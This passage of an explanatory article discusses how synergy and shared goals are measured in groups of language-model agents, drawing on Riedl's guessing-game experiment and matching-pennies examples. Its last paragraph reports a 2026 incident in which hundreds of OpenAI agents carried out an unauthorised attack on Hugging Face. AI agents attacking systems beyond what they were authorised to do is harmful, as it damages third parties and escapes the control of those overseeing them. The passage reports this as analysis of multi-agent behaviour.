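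The link to performance is weaker. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both were more likely to succeed (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both a common aim and different contributions from their members. The estimated effect of the instruction on success, through synergy, was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

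Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, showed similar synergy. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between totals that were too high and too low. Some Qwen3 agents got caught in endless reasoning about what the others would do.

Riedl acknowledges that the results come from a single task, that small samples make information hard to estimate, and that measures limited to pairs can miss more complex synergy. The experiment also didn't test whether a group outperforms one agent.

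### Joint information without a joint goal

Synergy can be high between opponents. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both choose at random, neither coin alone provides any information about who wins, but the two together determine it. The players have one bit of synergy, the same as the agents with the light, even though their goals are opposite.

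Agents can also share a goal without any joint information. If two players win whenever they both choose 0, and they always choose 0, their behaviour never varies, so the measure of joint information is zero.

In Riedl's game, the agents had a common goal because the instructions gave them one. The measures describe how their guesses fit together, but can't establish whether the group would keep pursuing the target if its members had to give something up to do so. Offering each agent a private bonus for high guesses could test this. A group with a strong joint goal would still reach the target, while agents that mainly pursued their own bonuses would overshoot. Unlike a measure of information alone, this test changes what the agents stand to gain, as the formal test for a collective agent allows.

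Counting agents by who communicates with whom is no more reliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents carried out an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents joined the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. The other 500 or so communicated with them but did not join, so anyone who had treated all 1,200 as one agent would have been wrong about two-fifths of them. The figures also can't show that shared weights led the agents to act together, because Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models that took part, which implies that there were others.
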